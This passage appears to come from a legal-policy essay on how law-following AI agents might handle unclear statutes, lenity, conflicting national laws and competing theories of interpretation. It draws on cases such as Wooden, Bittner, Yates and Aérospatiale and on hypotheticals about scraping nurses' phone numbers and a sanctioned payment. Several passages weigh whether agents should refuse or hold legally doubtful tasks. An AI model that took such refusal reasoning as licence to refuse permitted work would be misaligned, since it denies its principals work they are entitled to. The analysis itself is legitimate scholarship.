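Judges disagree about how unclear a statute must be before lenity applies. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court spoke of a "grievous ambiguity". Harawa reports that every federal court of appeals has since applied that standard in some cases and required only a reasonable doubt about the statute's meaning in others.

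Two justices argued about the standard for lenity in the Supreme Court's *Wooden v. United States* (2022). William Wooden had burgled ten storage units in one building on one night. Years later, when he was prosecuted for possessing a gun illegally, he faced at least fifteen years in prison if he had committed the burglaries "on occasions different from one another". All nine justices agreed that he hadn't. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought lenity was the real explanation, because reasonable people could count one occasion or ten, and any reasonable doubt about a penal law should favour liberty. He asked readers to imagine a sheriff seizing their home under a loosely written statute, and a judge allowing it because the ambiguity was real but not grievous.

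Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied that a court should turn to lenity only after using every other tool of interpretation, and that by then it will almost always have found a best reading. He therefore thought lenity should matter "rarely if ever". He feared that a lower threshold would produce inconsistent results because "ambiguity is in the eye of the beholder", and Farnsworth's experiments with law students support that worry. He shared Gorsuch's concern about fair warning, but would address it by requiring prosecutors to prove that the defendant had a guilty mind and, for some offences, knew his conduct was unlawful.

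Gorsuch applied his own view in the Supreme Court's *Bittner v. United States* (2023). Alexandru Bittner had failed for five years to file an annual report on his foreign bank accounts, which left 272 accounts unreported, counting an account once for each year it was missed. The maximum fine for a violation that wasn't wilful was $10,000. He owed at most $50,000 if each missing report was one violation, but up to $2.72 million if each unreported account was. The Court chose the smaller figure by five votes to four.

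Gorsuch's opinion added that lenity led to the same result, even though the fine was civil. The government's letters and fact sheets had told the public to expect one penalty per report, and the word "violation" had to mean the same in a neighbouring criminal provision. Counting by account under that provision could have meant 1,360 years in prison for someone who acted wilfully. But SCOTUSblog's *Bittner v. United States* reports that only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined that part of the opinion.

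Defendants have won several cases since then, but the Court hasn't settled the threshold. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), it held that a federal bribery statute doesn't cover gifts that local officials receive as thanks for past acts. Gorsuch wrote that "lenity is what's at work behind today's decision" (quoted in the New York Sun's *A Lion of Lenity*). *The Future of Criminal Statutory Interpretation* describes the Court as moving towards his view in *Hewitt v. United States* (2025), a 5–4 ruling on who benefits from a law that shortened some sentences. In January 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Barrett v. United States*, all nine justices held that Congress hadn't clearly authorised two convictions for a single act that violated two parts of a firearms statute. Cooke reported that Gorsuch had suggested at oral argument that this demand for clarity follows from lenity.

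The next test is *Beaird v. United States*, in which a man's sentence for illegal gun possession depended on whether a seventeen-round magazine has a "large capacity". The sentencing guidelines don't define the phrase, but official commentary on them does, and the trial judge deferred to it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Lenity After Loper Bright* (2026), a post from an advocacy group, argues that lenity should resolve such doubts instead. The Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* page listed no decision in the case as of November 9, 2026.

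Most of these cases would not help an agent decide what to do, because the courts were deciding how severely to punish conduct that was clearly illegal. Wooden had committed burglary, Bittner had failed to file, and Beaird pleaded guilty. Lenity is relevant to an agent's choice only when it is unclear whether the act is illegal at all, as it was in *Van Buren* and *Snyder*.

### Whether the reasons extend to an agent

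It is hard to claim fair warning on an agent's own behalf, because no court will send it to prison and, unlike McBoyle, it can read every statute before it acts. Its principal can go to prison, however, and reading more law doesn't always give more warning. An agent advising Bittner would have found official letters indicating a single penalty per report, and would have struggled as much as any accountant to foresee a fine 272 times the stated maximum. Gorsuch accepts that few people have ever read statutes in their free time, but he values fair warning because it stops the government from punishing people under rules it makes up afterwards. That reason applies to a principal however well informed her agent is.

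Courts might come to expect more of people who have capable agents. If anyone can ask an AI model what a statute means, prosecutors may argue that wording that used to confuse the public now gives fair warning. That argument would be reasonable for a statute that is merely long and technical, but mistaken for one with two plausible readings, because consulting a model can only reveal that there are two.

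The principal can still claim lenity if a prosecutor charges her. But that claim doesn't entitle her to the agent's help in doing the act, and fair warning alone gives the agent no reason to go ahead.

Lenity's concern for legislatures applies better to AI agents. An agent's refusal does not convict anyone, and private developers, like locksmiths, may turn down doubtful work. But lenity puts the burden of getting an unclear statute changed on the government, which can approach Congress more easily than a defendant can. Agents that refused every task that a statute could defensibly be read to prohibit would shift that burden to everyone else.

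This worry would be more serious if a statute required developers to build law-following agents, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose for high-stakes uses. Regulators could then fine a developer because its agent had taken the more permissive of two plausible readings, the kind of penalty lenity is supposed to prevent. The statute would need its own protection for developers who acted on a reasonable reading. Without that protection, developers would probably train every agent to take the strictest reading.

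The analogy to lenity is weakest on timing. A court applies lenity after the act, when any victim has already suffered the loss, while an agent can often still ask the person at risk, wait, or do the job another way.

Gorsuch's side can answer that protection from punishment is worth little if nobody may rely on it in advance. That is a fair point about people, who have to plan their lives around the law. But anyone who relies on lenity is betting that a court will find the statute unclear enough, and the Supreme Court hasn't said how unclear it must be. If Kavanaugh's standard prevails, an agent that relied on lenity would almost always be relying on a rule the court won't apply.

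### Statutes that protect people

Courts also have an opposing canon, under which they read a remedial statute, one meant to protect people or repair a wrong, broadly enough to achieve its purpose. In *Tcherepnin v. Knight* (1967), people who had put money into a failing savings association wanted to sue under the federal securities laws, but it was unclear whether their shares counted as securities. The Supreme Court relied partly on this canon in holding that they did.

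Fraud in selling securities is both a ground for a lawsuit and a crime, so the two canons can apply to the same word. According to Gorsuch's opinion in *Bittner*, lenity applies to a provision that has both civil and criminal uses. The Court hasn't always followed that rule. In *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), landowners and loggers challenged a regulation that defined "harm" to an endangered animal to include destroying its habitat in a way that kills or injures it. They invoked lenity because violations can be crimes, but the Court upheld the regulation, relying partly on the broad protective purpose of the Endangered Species Act.

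Many judges distrust the protective canon. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court in another 1995 case, called it the "last redoubt of losing causes". Nearly every statute protects some people by burdening others, so a lawyer can call almost any statute protective, including the CFAA, which protects computer owners. The canon is therefore a poor way to choose between readings, but it does show that a narrow reading can benefit the actor by leaving someone else unprotected, which lenity doesn't take into account. A judge can leave that person to bring a civil suit, but an agent may itself be about to cause the injury.

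### The argument for staying away from the line

American courts don't always show lenity to people who act where the law is unclear. In 1949 a truck carrying carbon disulphide, a highly flammable liquid, exploded in the Holland Tunnel and injured about sixty people. A federal regulation told drivers with such cargo to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable", and the trucking company argued that this was too vague to enforce. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952). It said it was not unfair to make someone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct take the risk of crossing the line.

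The prosecutors in *Boyce* had to prove that the company knew of a safer practicable route or had wilfully failed to look for one. This reasoning suits agents well because they can usually look for a safer route with very little effort.

But *Boyce* concerned explosives in a tunnel, where the reason for the prohibition was obvious. People who approach the limits of a computer-crime statute are often just using a website. An agent that treated every unclear prohibition like the one in *Boyce* would be constantly cautious for little benefit. And when every option is legally doubtful, as in the Idaho emergency, the agent has no safer option.

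### The nurses' phone numbers

Suppose a recruiter pays for an account on a nurses' association's online directory. The directory's terms forbid recruiters to open the pages that list home phone numbers, but the software lets any logged-in user open them. The recruiter asks her agent to collect 300 of the numbers. Under the CFAA, the agent's act is a crime only if a written rule is enough to put those pages off-limits without a technical barrier, a question *Van Buren* left open.

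If the agent follows the rule of lenity, it reads the statute narrowly and opens the pages. The statute's ambiguity does not hurt the recruiter, and the association can still sue her for breach of contract. But some of the nurses may have been keeping their phone numbers from a violent former partner, and they had no part in the decision to open the pages.

An agent that predicts court rulings also has to account for lenity, because a court might apply it even in a civil suit, as the Ninth Circuit did for Perplexity. Suppose the agent expects a court to settle on the strict reading in 40 percent of cases, settle on the narrow one in 35 percent, and remain in doubt in the other 25 percent. If reasonable doubt is enough for lenity, the recruiter's chance of winning is 60 percent. If the ambiguity must be grievous, perhaps only 5 of those 25 points qualify, and the court has to pick the better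 reading in the remaining 20. If it picks each reading half the time, her chance falls to 50 percent. The agent's decision could therefore depend on whether the court follows Gorsuch or Kavanaugh.

A precautionary agent does not open the pages. It can still write to the nurses through the directory's message form, or help the recruiter ask the association for permission. If the association agrees, its permission removes the doubt before the agent opens the pages, which a later court ruling could not do.

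One middle view applies lenity when judging the recruiter's liability but still expects the agent to show restraint by refusing to open the pages. If the recruiter collects the numbers by hand and prosecutors charge her, an agent working for her defence lawyer should argue the narrow reading as strongly as it can. She may reasonably complain that the agent refused to do something it now argues was legal. On this view, the refusal is still justified because a court can later spare her a conviction but can't make the numbers private again.

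The refusal, like any warning on record, could help a prosecutor prove that the recruiter knew she was breaking the law. Legislators could bar prosecutors from using an agent's caution to prove its principal's guilt. US courts already apply a similar rule when a company makes something safer after an accident. The other side can't use the change to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs.

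Another middle view is that people should get the benefit of the doubt on minor offences but must hold back when the possible offence is grave. This fits O'Keefe and colleagues' view that some laws matter much more than others.

As in the Idaho emergency, the legal penalty can be a poor guide to how serious the harm is. Courts treat a heavy penalty as a reason to apply the rule of lenity, which English judges first developed partly on the assumption that Parliament would speak clearly when it meant to punish severely. An agent has reason for restraint when the harm would be grave. These reasons are compatible, because the defendant faces the penalty and the victim faces the harm, but an agent that ranked offences by their maximum sentence would confuse them.

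Under the CFAA, a first offence of this kind normally carries up to a year in prison, but up to five if the offender acted for commercial gain. An agent that ranked requests by maximum sentence would treat the recruiter's as more serious, and might refuse her and then collect the same 300 numbers for a hobbyist. The nurses would lose as much privacy either way. The agent should instead consider what would happen to the nurses if the strict reading is right, and refuse both requests unless the nurses or the association agree.

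If the restricted pages listed only which hospitals had vacancies, staying out of them would protect almost nobody. The agent could then open them for the recruiter, after telling her that the terms forbid it and that a court might side with the association.

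## When two countries' laws require opposite things

Countries often regulate the same act differently, and an agent can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest rule. If the nurses live in Germany and the recruiter lives in Ohio, for example, an agent that stays out of the nurses' directory breaks no country's law. This doesn't work in a true conflict of laws, where obeying one country's law requires breaking another's.

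### Stricter laws and opposite laws

In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished between foreign laws that allow conduct and those that require it. Nineteen states accused London reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, of conspiring to make some pollution coverage almost unobtainable in the United States. The reinsurers answered that British law allowed their conduct, and the British government supported them. Five of the nine justices found no conflict, because British law didn't require anything that American antitrust law prohibited. They held that two laws don't conflict if a person "can comply with the laws of both".

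An agent can apply this test fairly mechanically by checking whether each country's law requires, permits or forbids the act. The laws truly conflict only if one requires what another forbids. If one country lets a shop keep purchase records for up to two years and another for up to six months, deleting them at six months satisfies both.

But the test gives no weight to a country's deliberate choice to allow something. Britain had its own system for supervising reinsurers and had chosen to tolerate such agreements. An agent that always followed the strictest rule would let the strictest country set the rules for customers in other countries.

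In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen technology companies that they might break US consumer law if they censored Americans, or weakened the security of Americans' data, to satisfy foreign rules such as the EU's Digital Services Act. He suspected that some would be tempted to apply one policy everywhere because it is simpler. His letter states a regulator's view and does not bind courts, but an agent can no longer assume that following the strictest rule is safe worldwide.

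The agent should usually split the task by territory. If it moderates posts, it can hide a post from readers in Paris and leave it up for readers in Chicago. Apple did something similar in February 2025, when it withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after the UK government reportedly demanded access to encrypted data. Splitting fails when a single act has effects in both places. For example, a message between people in London and Chicago can't be securely encrypted for one of them if the other's government can read it.

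### When an American court wants European data

Court orders come closer to true conflicts. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York, hearing copyright claims by the New York Times and others, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete and chats that privacy laws required it to delete. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, so if a user in Lyon asked OpenAI to delete a chat, it was under opposite legal requirements.

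That law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has exceptions that resolve only part of the conflict. A company may keep data that it needs for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU law or a member state's law, so an American order doesn't count. The exception for legal claims could cover a chat that reproduces a newspaper article, but it is much harder to apply to millions of chats about subjects like recipes and divorces.

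An agent handling deletions at the time could have moved the chats out of ordinary use, told users that it hadn't erased their chats, and alerted OpenAI's lawyers so they could ask the judge to narrow the order. OpenAI did contest the order, and its duty to keep new logs ended that September, although it had to keep the logs it had already saved. In January 2026, a district judge upheld a separate order to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

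American courts have a standard method for requests like these. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa wanted documents from the French manufacturers, but a French statute made it a crime to give such documents to foreign courts outside official channels. The Supreme Court held that an American judge could still order the manufacturers to produce them, but should first weigh how important the documents are to the case, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether the parties can get it some other way, and how much either country's important interests would suffer.

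Suppose an American court wants emails from a company's Dublin office. If the request covers every employee's email for five years, the company has a good argument for narrowing it. If it covers twelve messages between two managers about a dangerous product, the court will very probably insist on getting them. Under the GDPR, a foreign court order isn't enough by itself to justify sending the emails, but some transfers that are necessary for legal claims are allowed. An agent could search the emails in Dublin, remove the names of uninvolved people, and send only the relevant messages under a confidentiality order. This sorting used to be expensive, and if agents make it cheap, fewer companies will be able to say that they can't obey both laws.

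### Why the agent shouldn't do the balancing itself

Courts' experience with lists of factors like the one in *Aérospatiale* gives reason to doubt that an agent could weigh them reliably on its own. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* recounts that the trial judge in *Hartford* applied a seven-factor test and dismissed the case out of respect for British policy, but the appeals court applied the same factors and reinstated it.

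Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Hartford*, used a different list of factors and thought they pointed clearly towards Britain. The blog shows that he quoted the half of one factor about where the conduct took place but left out the half about where its effects were felt. From the next factor, he mentioned the defendants' nationality but omitted the people the law was meant to protect. Farnsworth and colleagues' experiments would lead one to expect such selectivity. Scalia later criticised case-by-case adjustment of how far statutes reach abroad, and in 2004 the Supreme Court called one such approach "too complex to prove workable".

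Courts still use the *Aérospatiale* factors for document requests, which the judge can adjust and whose results the judge can supervise. An agent can collect the facts that bear on each factor and predict how the judge will weigh them, but it has no authority to decide that one country's interests matter less than another's.

### Laws against obeying foreign laws

Some governments create these conflicts on purpose. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. After the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg. Telekom gave no reason. Its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

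In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's ban on complying with certain American sanctions applied even though no American official had ordered Telekom to do anything. A company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was complying with the sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. If Telekom couldn't prove this, the German court could annul the cancellation, unless that would cause Telekom disproportionate losses. In judging that, the court could consider that Telekom hadn't asked the European Commission for an exemption.

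Whether the cancellation was legal thus depended on Telekom's motive. Telekom had sent identical letters to several other companies with Iranian connections, which made its motive easier to guess. When an agent cancels a contract, its log might reveal the reason by showing that it checked the American sanctions list a second earlier. Recording a different reason would be a lie, so the company should seek the exemption before it lets an agent cancel any contracts.

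The conflict between American and European law has since shrunk. In September 2025, after UN sanctions on Iran returned, the EU also froze the assets of major Iranian banks, so the two now mostly require the same thing for those banks. The EU has no comparable sanctions on Cuba.

After the United States sanctioned five Chinese refineries for allegedly buying Iranian oil, China's commerce ministry ordered on May 2, 2026, that the sanctions "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed", in the translation by Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions*. The ministry had held this power since 2021 but had never used it. Squire Patton Boggs' *China issues its first blocking order* notes that the announcement doesn't specify who has to comply. The underlying rules apply to Chinese parties, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and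 Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), so it isn't obvious that an American bank's Shanghai branch must obey.

A State Council regulation from April applies more broadly. On May 15, the justice ministry used it against an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The ministry forbade any organisation or individual to help with the investigative measures it objected to. An agent that gathered Nuctech's records in Beijing for officials in Brussels could break that ban wherever its principal was.

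Even ordinary research has become risky. According to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), another April regulation lets Chinese authorities act against anyone who collects supply-chain information in China in violation of Chinese law. On August 5, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported countermeasures against six US organisations that China accuses of supporting sanctions over Xinjiang. One of them, Altana Technologies, makes software for mapping supply chains. American customs law presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour, so importers need such research. A manager who asks an agent to trace a shirt's cotton may not realise that the request raises a legal question.

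### Choosing whose law to follow

If a conflict remains after these steps, the agent needs a rule for choosing which law to follow. The simplest is to follow the law of the place where the act happens. That works for a car crash, but a cloud provider may move an agent's work from a server in Ireland to one in Oregon on the same day. The law of the principal's home country is more stable, but a principal can choose its home by registering a company there, and the people it harms have no say in that choice. The law of the affected person's country protects that person and fits data protection well. It gives no clear answer for sanctions, because American officials would say the people affected are those Iran threatens, while Chinese officials would say it is the refinery.

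Lawyers who work across borders face a smaller version of this problem, and the American Bar Association's Model Rule 8.5(b) tells them which place's professional rules to follow. A lawyer in a court case generally follows the rules of the place where the court sits. For other work, she follows the rules of the place where she acted or, if her conduct has its predominant effect elsewhere, the rules of that place. She is safe from discipline if she follows the rules of a place where she reasonably believes the predominant effect will occur. The official comment applies Rule 8.5(b) to international practice unless a treaty or an agreement between regulators provides otherwise.

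A developer could adopt the same scheme for an agent. It would give definite answers in the discovery cases because the court is in the United States, though a user in Lyon might think her own country's law should govern her chats. It would also work for many everyday tasks. For example, an agent in New York that writes to tenants in Toronto would follow Ontario's rules on what a landlord may say.

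The safe harbour is the best part of the rule and the hardest to copy. It works because the states that adopt the rule agree not to discipline a lawyer for a reasonable choice. Neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry has made a similar promise, so an agent that followed the rule could still expose its principal to punishment. The rule doesn't protect lawyers from prosecution either.

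### One payment under the four policies

Suppose a Chinese subsidiary of an American bank uses an agent to process payments, and a customer in Shandong asks the agent to send $2 million to one of the five refineries. American law forbids the payment because the dollars would pass through a bank in New York, but China's order forbids the subsidiary from using the American sanctions as a reason to refuse.

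The agent should first look for a way to avoid the conflict. Paying in yuan would keep the money out of the American banking system, but Stephenson Harwood points out that foreign banks may face "secondary" sanctions for significant dealings with the refineries and risk losing access to that system. For a bank with no American owner, this is closer to a threat than a legal prohibition, and a law-following agent could treat it as a business risk for the bank to judge. This subsidiary has less freedom, because its parent's American staff generally may not help with a payment they couldn't make themselves. The bank can also ask the US Treasury for a licence, and China's rules let a company apply to the commerce ministry for an exemption. Suppose the refinery insists on dollars and both governments refuse.

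The cautious-reading policy doesn't help here, because paying breaks American law, refusing breaks Chinese law, and holding the money amounts to refusing. No court can decide which law prevails, as one eventually could in the Idaho emergency. The agent could break the tie by choosing the option it can undo, which is to hold the payment. But that rule always favours the government that wants an act stopped or a record kept, which is the American one both here and in the ChatGPT case.

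Prediction also fails, because the agent can be fairly confident that an American court would penalise the payment and somewhat confident that a Chinese court would penalise the refusal, and both could hear a case. Ignoring the court that is less likely to catch the bank would make the agent an "AI henchman". The agent can still predict how an American court would treat Chinese compulsion. The Transnational Litigation Blog explains that US courts may excuse a violation that foreign law compelled, if the defendant would probably have suffered severe sanctions and tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. Having applied for the licence and the exemption would help to show good faith. Severity would be harder to show, because China's blocking rules don't say how large the fines are. The doctrine also grew out of antitrust and document disputes, so relying on it in a sanctions case would be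 risky.

Escalating to a person is the best option, at least at first, because only people can negotiate with the two governments. But the answer may depend on whom the agent asks, since a manager in New York can't lawfully approve the payment and a manager in Shanghai may not be able to lawfully refuse it. Once both governments have refused to compromise, the agent's choice of whom to ask only determines which employee will break a law.

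Delay can also lead to lawsuits. Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled energy company, wired about $40 million through two American banks in July 2023. According to Morrison Foerster, the banks never completed the transfers, and the recipient went on the US sanctions list only in February 2024. Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai in early 2026, and both cases were still pending that summer. Waiting might occasionally work, though, since President Trump said after his May visit to China that he was considering lifting the sanctions on the refineries.

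Letting the bank choose doesn't fit this case, because no plausible reading of American law permits the payment and, if the order binds the bank, no plausible reading of Chinese law permits refusing it. If the agent let the bank choose anyway, the bank would compare penalties. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion over breaches of US sanctions. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the EU Blocking Statute is €500,000. Comparing penalties would nearly always lead banks to follow American law, and it would give other governments a reason to raise theirs.

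The agent should hold the payment while the bank applies to both governments, and tell the customer why. If both refuse, it should leave the choice of which law to break to the bank's senior management, and neither pay nor reject the payment on its own initiative. Holding the money may itself violate China's order. A developer that sells agents to banks in both countries should state this default in advance, so that customers can decide whether they want it.

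### When countries share a text and disagree about it

China's April regulation allows for settling overlapping claims of jurisdiction through treaties, diplomacy or talks between authorities, according to Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire*. Governments could use these methods, but a bank's agent can't. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states use agents that carry out their instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. A government could trust a rival's promise more if the rival's agents refused to break it, and might need less intrusive inspections to check compliance.

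A treaty can remove a conflict only if its parties read it the same way. *Aérospatiale* was partly a dispute over how to read the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad that both France and the United States had joined. France told the Supreme Court that the treaty was the only permissible route unless the country where the evidence was located agreed otherwise, but the Court held that using it was optional. If each government had built agents to follow its own reading of the treaty, the American agents would have demanded the documents directly and the French agents would have refused.

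One of the two remedies Maas and Olasunkanmi consider is for agents to apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Its rules call for interpreting a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. This would probably rule out some self-serving readings, but lawyers who apply the same method can still disagree. Under the convention, later practice also counts if it establishes the parties' agreement about what the treaty means. A government with a million agents acting on its preferred reading could quickly create a great deal of practice, and other parties would have to object promptly to avoid seeming to agree.

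The other remedy is to write special interpretive rules into the treaty and create a body to settle disputes. This is much stronger, because the agents could ask that body about an unclear clause before acting, as the Second Circuit could have asked New York's highest court. But governments don't always accept such rulings. In 2016, an arbitral tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected many of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to recognise the award. A treaty-following agent in the Chinese coastguard would have had to know whether to follow the tribunal's reading of the treaty or its own government's. Unless the parties settle whose reading counts before they build the agents, each can keep its promise as it understands it and still do something the other thought the treaty prohibited.

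## Which theory of interpretation the agent should apply

The Vienna Convention sets out an agreed method for interpreting treaties, but no comparable rule binds American federal judges interpreting statutes, and they disagree about how to do it. Textualists look for what the words meant to an ordinary reader when the legislature enacted them. Purposivists ask what problem the legislature was trying to solve and prefer the reading that solves it. Both use canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts, such as the presumption that a legislature doesn't waste words.

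Theories of interpretation usually lead to the same answer. When they don't, an agent could know the statute, the cases and the facts perfectly and still not know what to do.

### A fish and a "tangible object"

In 2007 an officer boarded John Yates's fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico, found 72 red grouper under the legal minimum of 20 inches, and told him to bring them back to port. Yates instead had a crew member throw them overboard and replace them with other fish. Prosecutors charged him under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron's accountants had shredded documents about the company. One section makes it a crime to destroy or falsify "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, and Yates was sentenced to 30 days.

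In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed that conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg, writing for four justices, accepted that a fish is an object one can touch. But she thought Congress had been dealing with corporate fraud and the destruction of records, and that "tangible object" here covered only things people use to record or preserve information, such as a hard drive. Justice Kagan, joined in dissent by Justice Scalia, the Court's best-known textualist, thought the phrase had its dictionary meaning.

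In Yates v. United States, where the Supreme Court had to decide whether a fish was a "tangible object" under a federal statute, canons of interpretation helped both sides. Under one canon, a word takes some of its meaning from its neighbours, so a "tangible object" listed after "record" and "document" should resemble them. Justice Alito, who cast the deciding vote, added that some of the statute's verbs don't fit a fish, because nobody can make a false entry in one. Justice Kagan answered that Congress put "any" before the list to make it broad. In 1950 the law professor Karl Llewellyn published a list of more than two dozen canons, each paired with one that pointed the other way.

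The statute's purpose didn't settle the matter either. If Congress wanted to stop companies shredding records, the fish fall outside the statute. Kagan thought Congress wanted to stop people destroying evidence, and she saw no reason to punish a fisherman who shreds his catch log but not one who dumps the catch. A purposivist has to decide how broadly to describe the purpose before deciding a case.

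An agent that a developer has labelled "textualist" will still face open questions. In *Van Buren*, for example, the majority and the dissent disagreed even though both argued mainly from the statute's words. But the label does rule out some arguments, which in many cases changes the answer.

### Noticing that the dispute is about method

Suppose the privacy statute that applies to the lender's agent protects "medical records". A textualist would probably let the lender share the borrower's hospital debts, since most people wouldn't call an unpaid bill a medical record. A purposivist would probably forbid it, because a debt to a cancer clinic reveals the illness that the statute was meant to keep private. If the agent reports a 50 percent chance that sharing is legal, it may seem unsure what the words mean or what the legislature wanted, even if it is sure of both and unsure only which matters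 more.

When the agent is unsure which theory of interpretation to apply, more research on the words "medical record" won't help it, but research on how the relevant court reads statutes might. Misjudging one statute is a single error, but an agent that applies the wrong theory will misread privacy law, tax law and fishing law in the same direction, and so will all its copies.

As a simple check, the agent can answer the question twice, once as a textualist and once as a purposivist. If the answers differ, much of the doubt is about which method of interpretation to use.

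### Adopting one theory

A developer could pick the theory it thinks most likely to be right and build it into the agent. Users would know what to expect, and nobody could accuse the agent of switching methods to reach a result.

Cox (2023) argues in *The Uncertain Judge* that it is a mistake for anyone with real doubts about their favourite theory of interpretation to simply follow it. Suppose a judge gives her favourite theory a 45 percent chance of being right and two rivals 30 and 25 percent. If the favourite recommends a ruling that is wrong under both rivals, she has a 55 percent chance of doing wrong by following it. Even a judge who is 90 percent sure of her favourite may have reason to depart from it, if departing would be a trivial error under that theory but following it would be a grave error under the rival.

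*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) applies the argument to machines that decide legal disputes. People who build these machines tend to assume that they must choose one set of rules, even when they aren't sure which is right. Being unsure which rules are right is a different problem from giving a machine bad instructions. Cox recalls a children's programme in which two children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and the robot puts the children in the trash. The children knew what they wanted but expressed it badly. A developer who doesn't know whether its agent should be a textualist can't solve the problem by writing clearer instructions.

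### Copying the court's method

An agent has no authority to decide which theory of interpretation is right, which makes its task easier than a judge's in one way. It can read each statute as the court with jurisdiction would. In 2003, Connecticut's legislature told the state's courts not to look beyond a statute's text when the meaning is plain and the result isn't absurd. A Texas statute lets courts consider a law's purpose and legislative history even when the text is clear. An agent working in both states can apply each state's rule to that state's statutes.

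Copying a court's method fits the prediction policy well and keeps the developer's own legal philosophy out of most cases. It is less useful in federal court, where judges generally don't treat interpretive method as binding precedent, so the method may depend on which judges hear the case. The appeals court in *Yates* upheld the conviction on the ordinary meaning of "tangible object", and an agent that copied its method would have wrongly expected the Supreme Court to do the same.

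Copying the courts' method of interpretation doesn't help where no court will rule. For example, whether a limited air campaign counts as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution depends partly on whether one starts from the word itself or from Congress's worry about another Vietnam. An agent working for the president would have no judicial method to copy, so its developer's choice of method could determine whether it schedules the strikes.

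### Acting only where the theories agree

One option is for the agent to do only what every respectable theory of interpretation allows. This applies the cautious-reading policy to the choice of theory, and it has the same drawbacks. The lender's agent would keep the debts private, which seems right, but the Idaho hospital's agent would again have no permitted option.

Cox discusses a similar principle for judges, under which a judge shouldn't choose an option that might be wrong if another is definitely permissible. Treating this principle as a rule of law leads to a contradiction, because the judge would believe both that reversing a decision is probably lawful and, because of the rule, that it is certainly unlawful. Cox avoids this by separating what the law requires from what it is rational to do while unsure of the law. The distinction is useful for agents too. An agent that holds back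 because the theories disagree should tell its principal that the act may well be legal. Reporting that the act is illegal would misstate the law, and other people may rely on the misstatement.

### Weighing the theories

Cox sketches one more approach, adapted from a proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart. The judge gives each theory a probability of being right and scores how right each option is under each theory. She multiplies each score by the theory's probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

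The worked example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether to overrule *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which had allowed racial segregation. An imaginary judge, Diomedes, is unsure which of three theories to use in interpreting the Constitution. Originalists follow what its words meant to those who adopted them, common-law constitutionalists let its meaning develop through precedent, and believers in natural law overturn deeply immoral rulings. Diomedes is mostly an originalist, and he thinks originalism favours keeping *Plessy*.

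| | Common-law constitutionalism | Originalism | Natural law | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the theory is right | 20% | 70% | 10% | |
| Score for abandoning *Plessy* | 8 | 3 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Score for following *Plessy* | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4.6 |

The total for abandoning *Plessy* is 0.2 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.7. Diomedes therefore votes to end segregation, against the theory he finds most plausible, because much more is at stake under the other two.

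The margin is tiny, and Cox points out that the result flips if originalism's score for following *Plessy* is 7 instead of 6. Careful scoring might deal with that, but a deeper problem is that the scores come from different theories, and nothing guarantees that they use the same units. An originalist who scored the two options 6 and 12 instead of 3 and 6 would still think that following *Plessy* is twice as good, but the totals would become 6.8 and 8.8, and the judge would uphold segregation. Stretching originalism's scale by 5 percent is enough to reverse the result. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and some think it has no solution.

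Some theories may not judge acts by degree. If a theory treats every unlawful act as simply wrong, no score can show how much worse one act is than another. A judge might also doubt that weighing theories is the right way to handle uncertainty about them, then doubt her answer to that question, and so on. Cox thinks this regress is a poor reason not to try, since ordinary decisions under risk raise it too, but presents weighing as a starting point and doesn't defend it as the solution.

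An agent can avoid part of the problem by measuring the harm to people in dollars, which are the same under either theory, instead of asking how wrong each theory considers an error. Suppose the lender's agent is 70 percent confident in textualism, which allows sharing the debts, and 30 percent confident in purposivism, which forbids it. Sharing then has a 30 percent chance of being illegal, as in the earlier example about consulting a lawyer, and the same comparison of losses favours withholding the debts, even though the theory the agent considers more likely allows sharing them. But this leaves out something that textualists care about, since they think that stretching a statute beyond its words takes power from the legislature even when nobody loses money.

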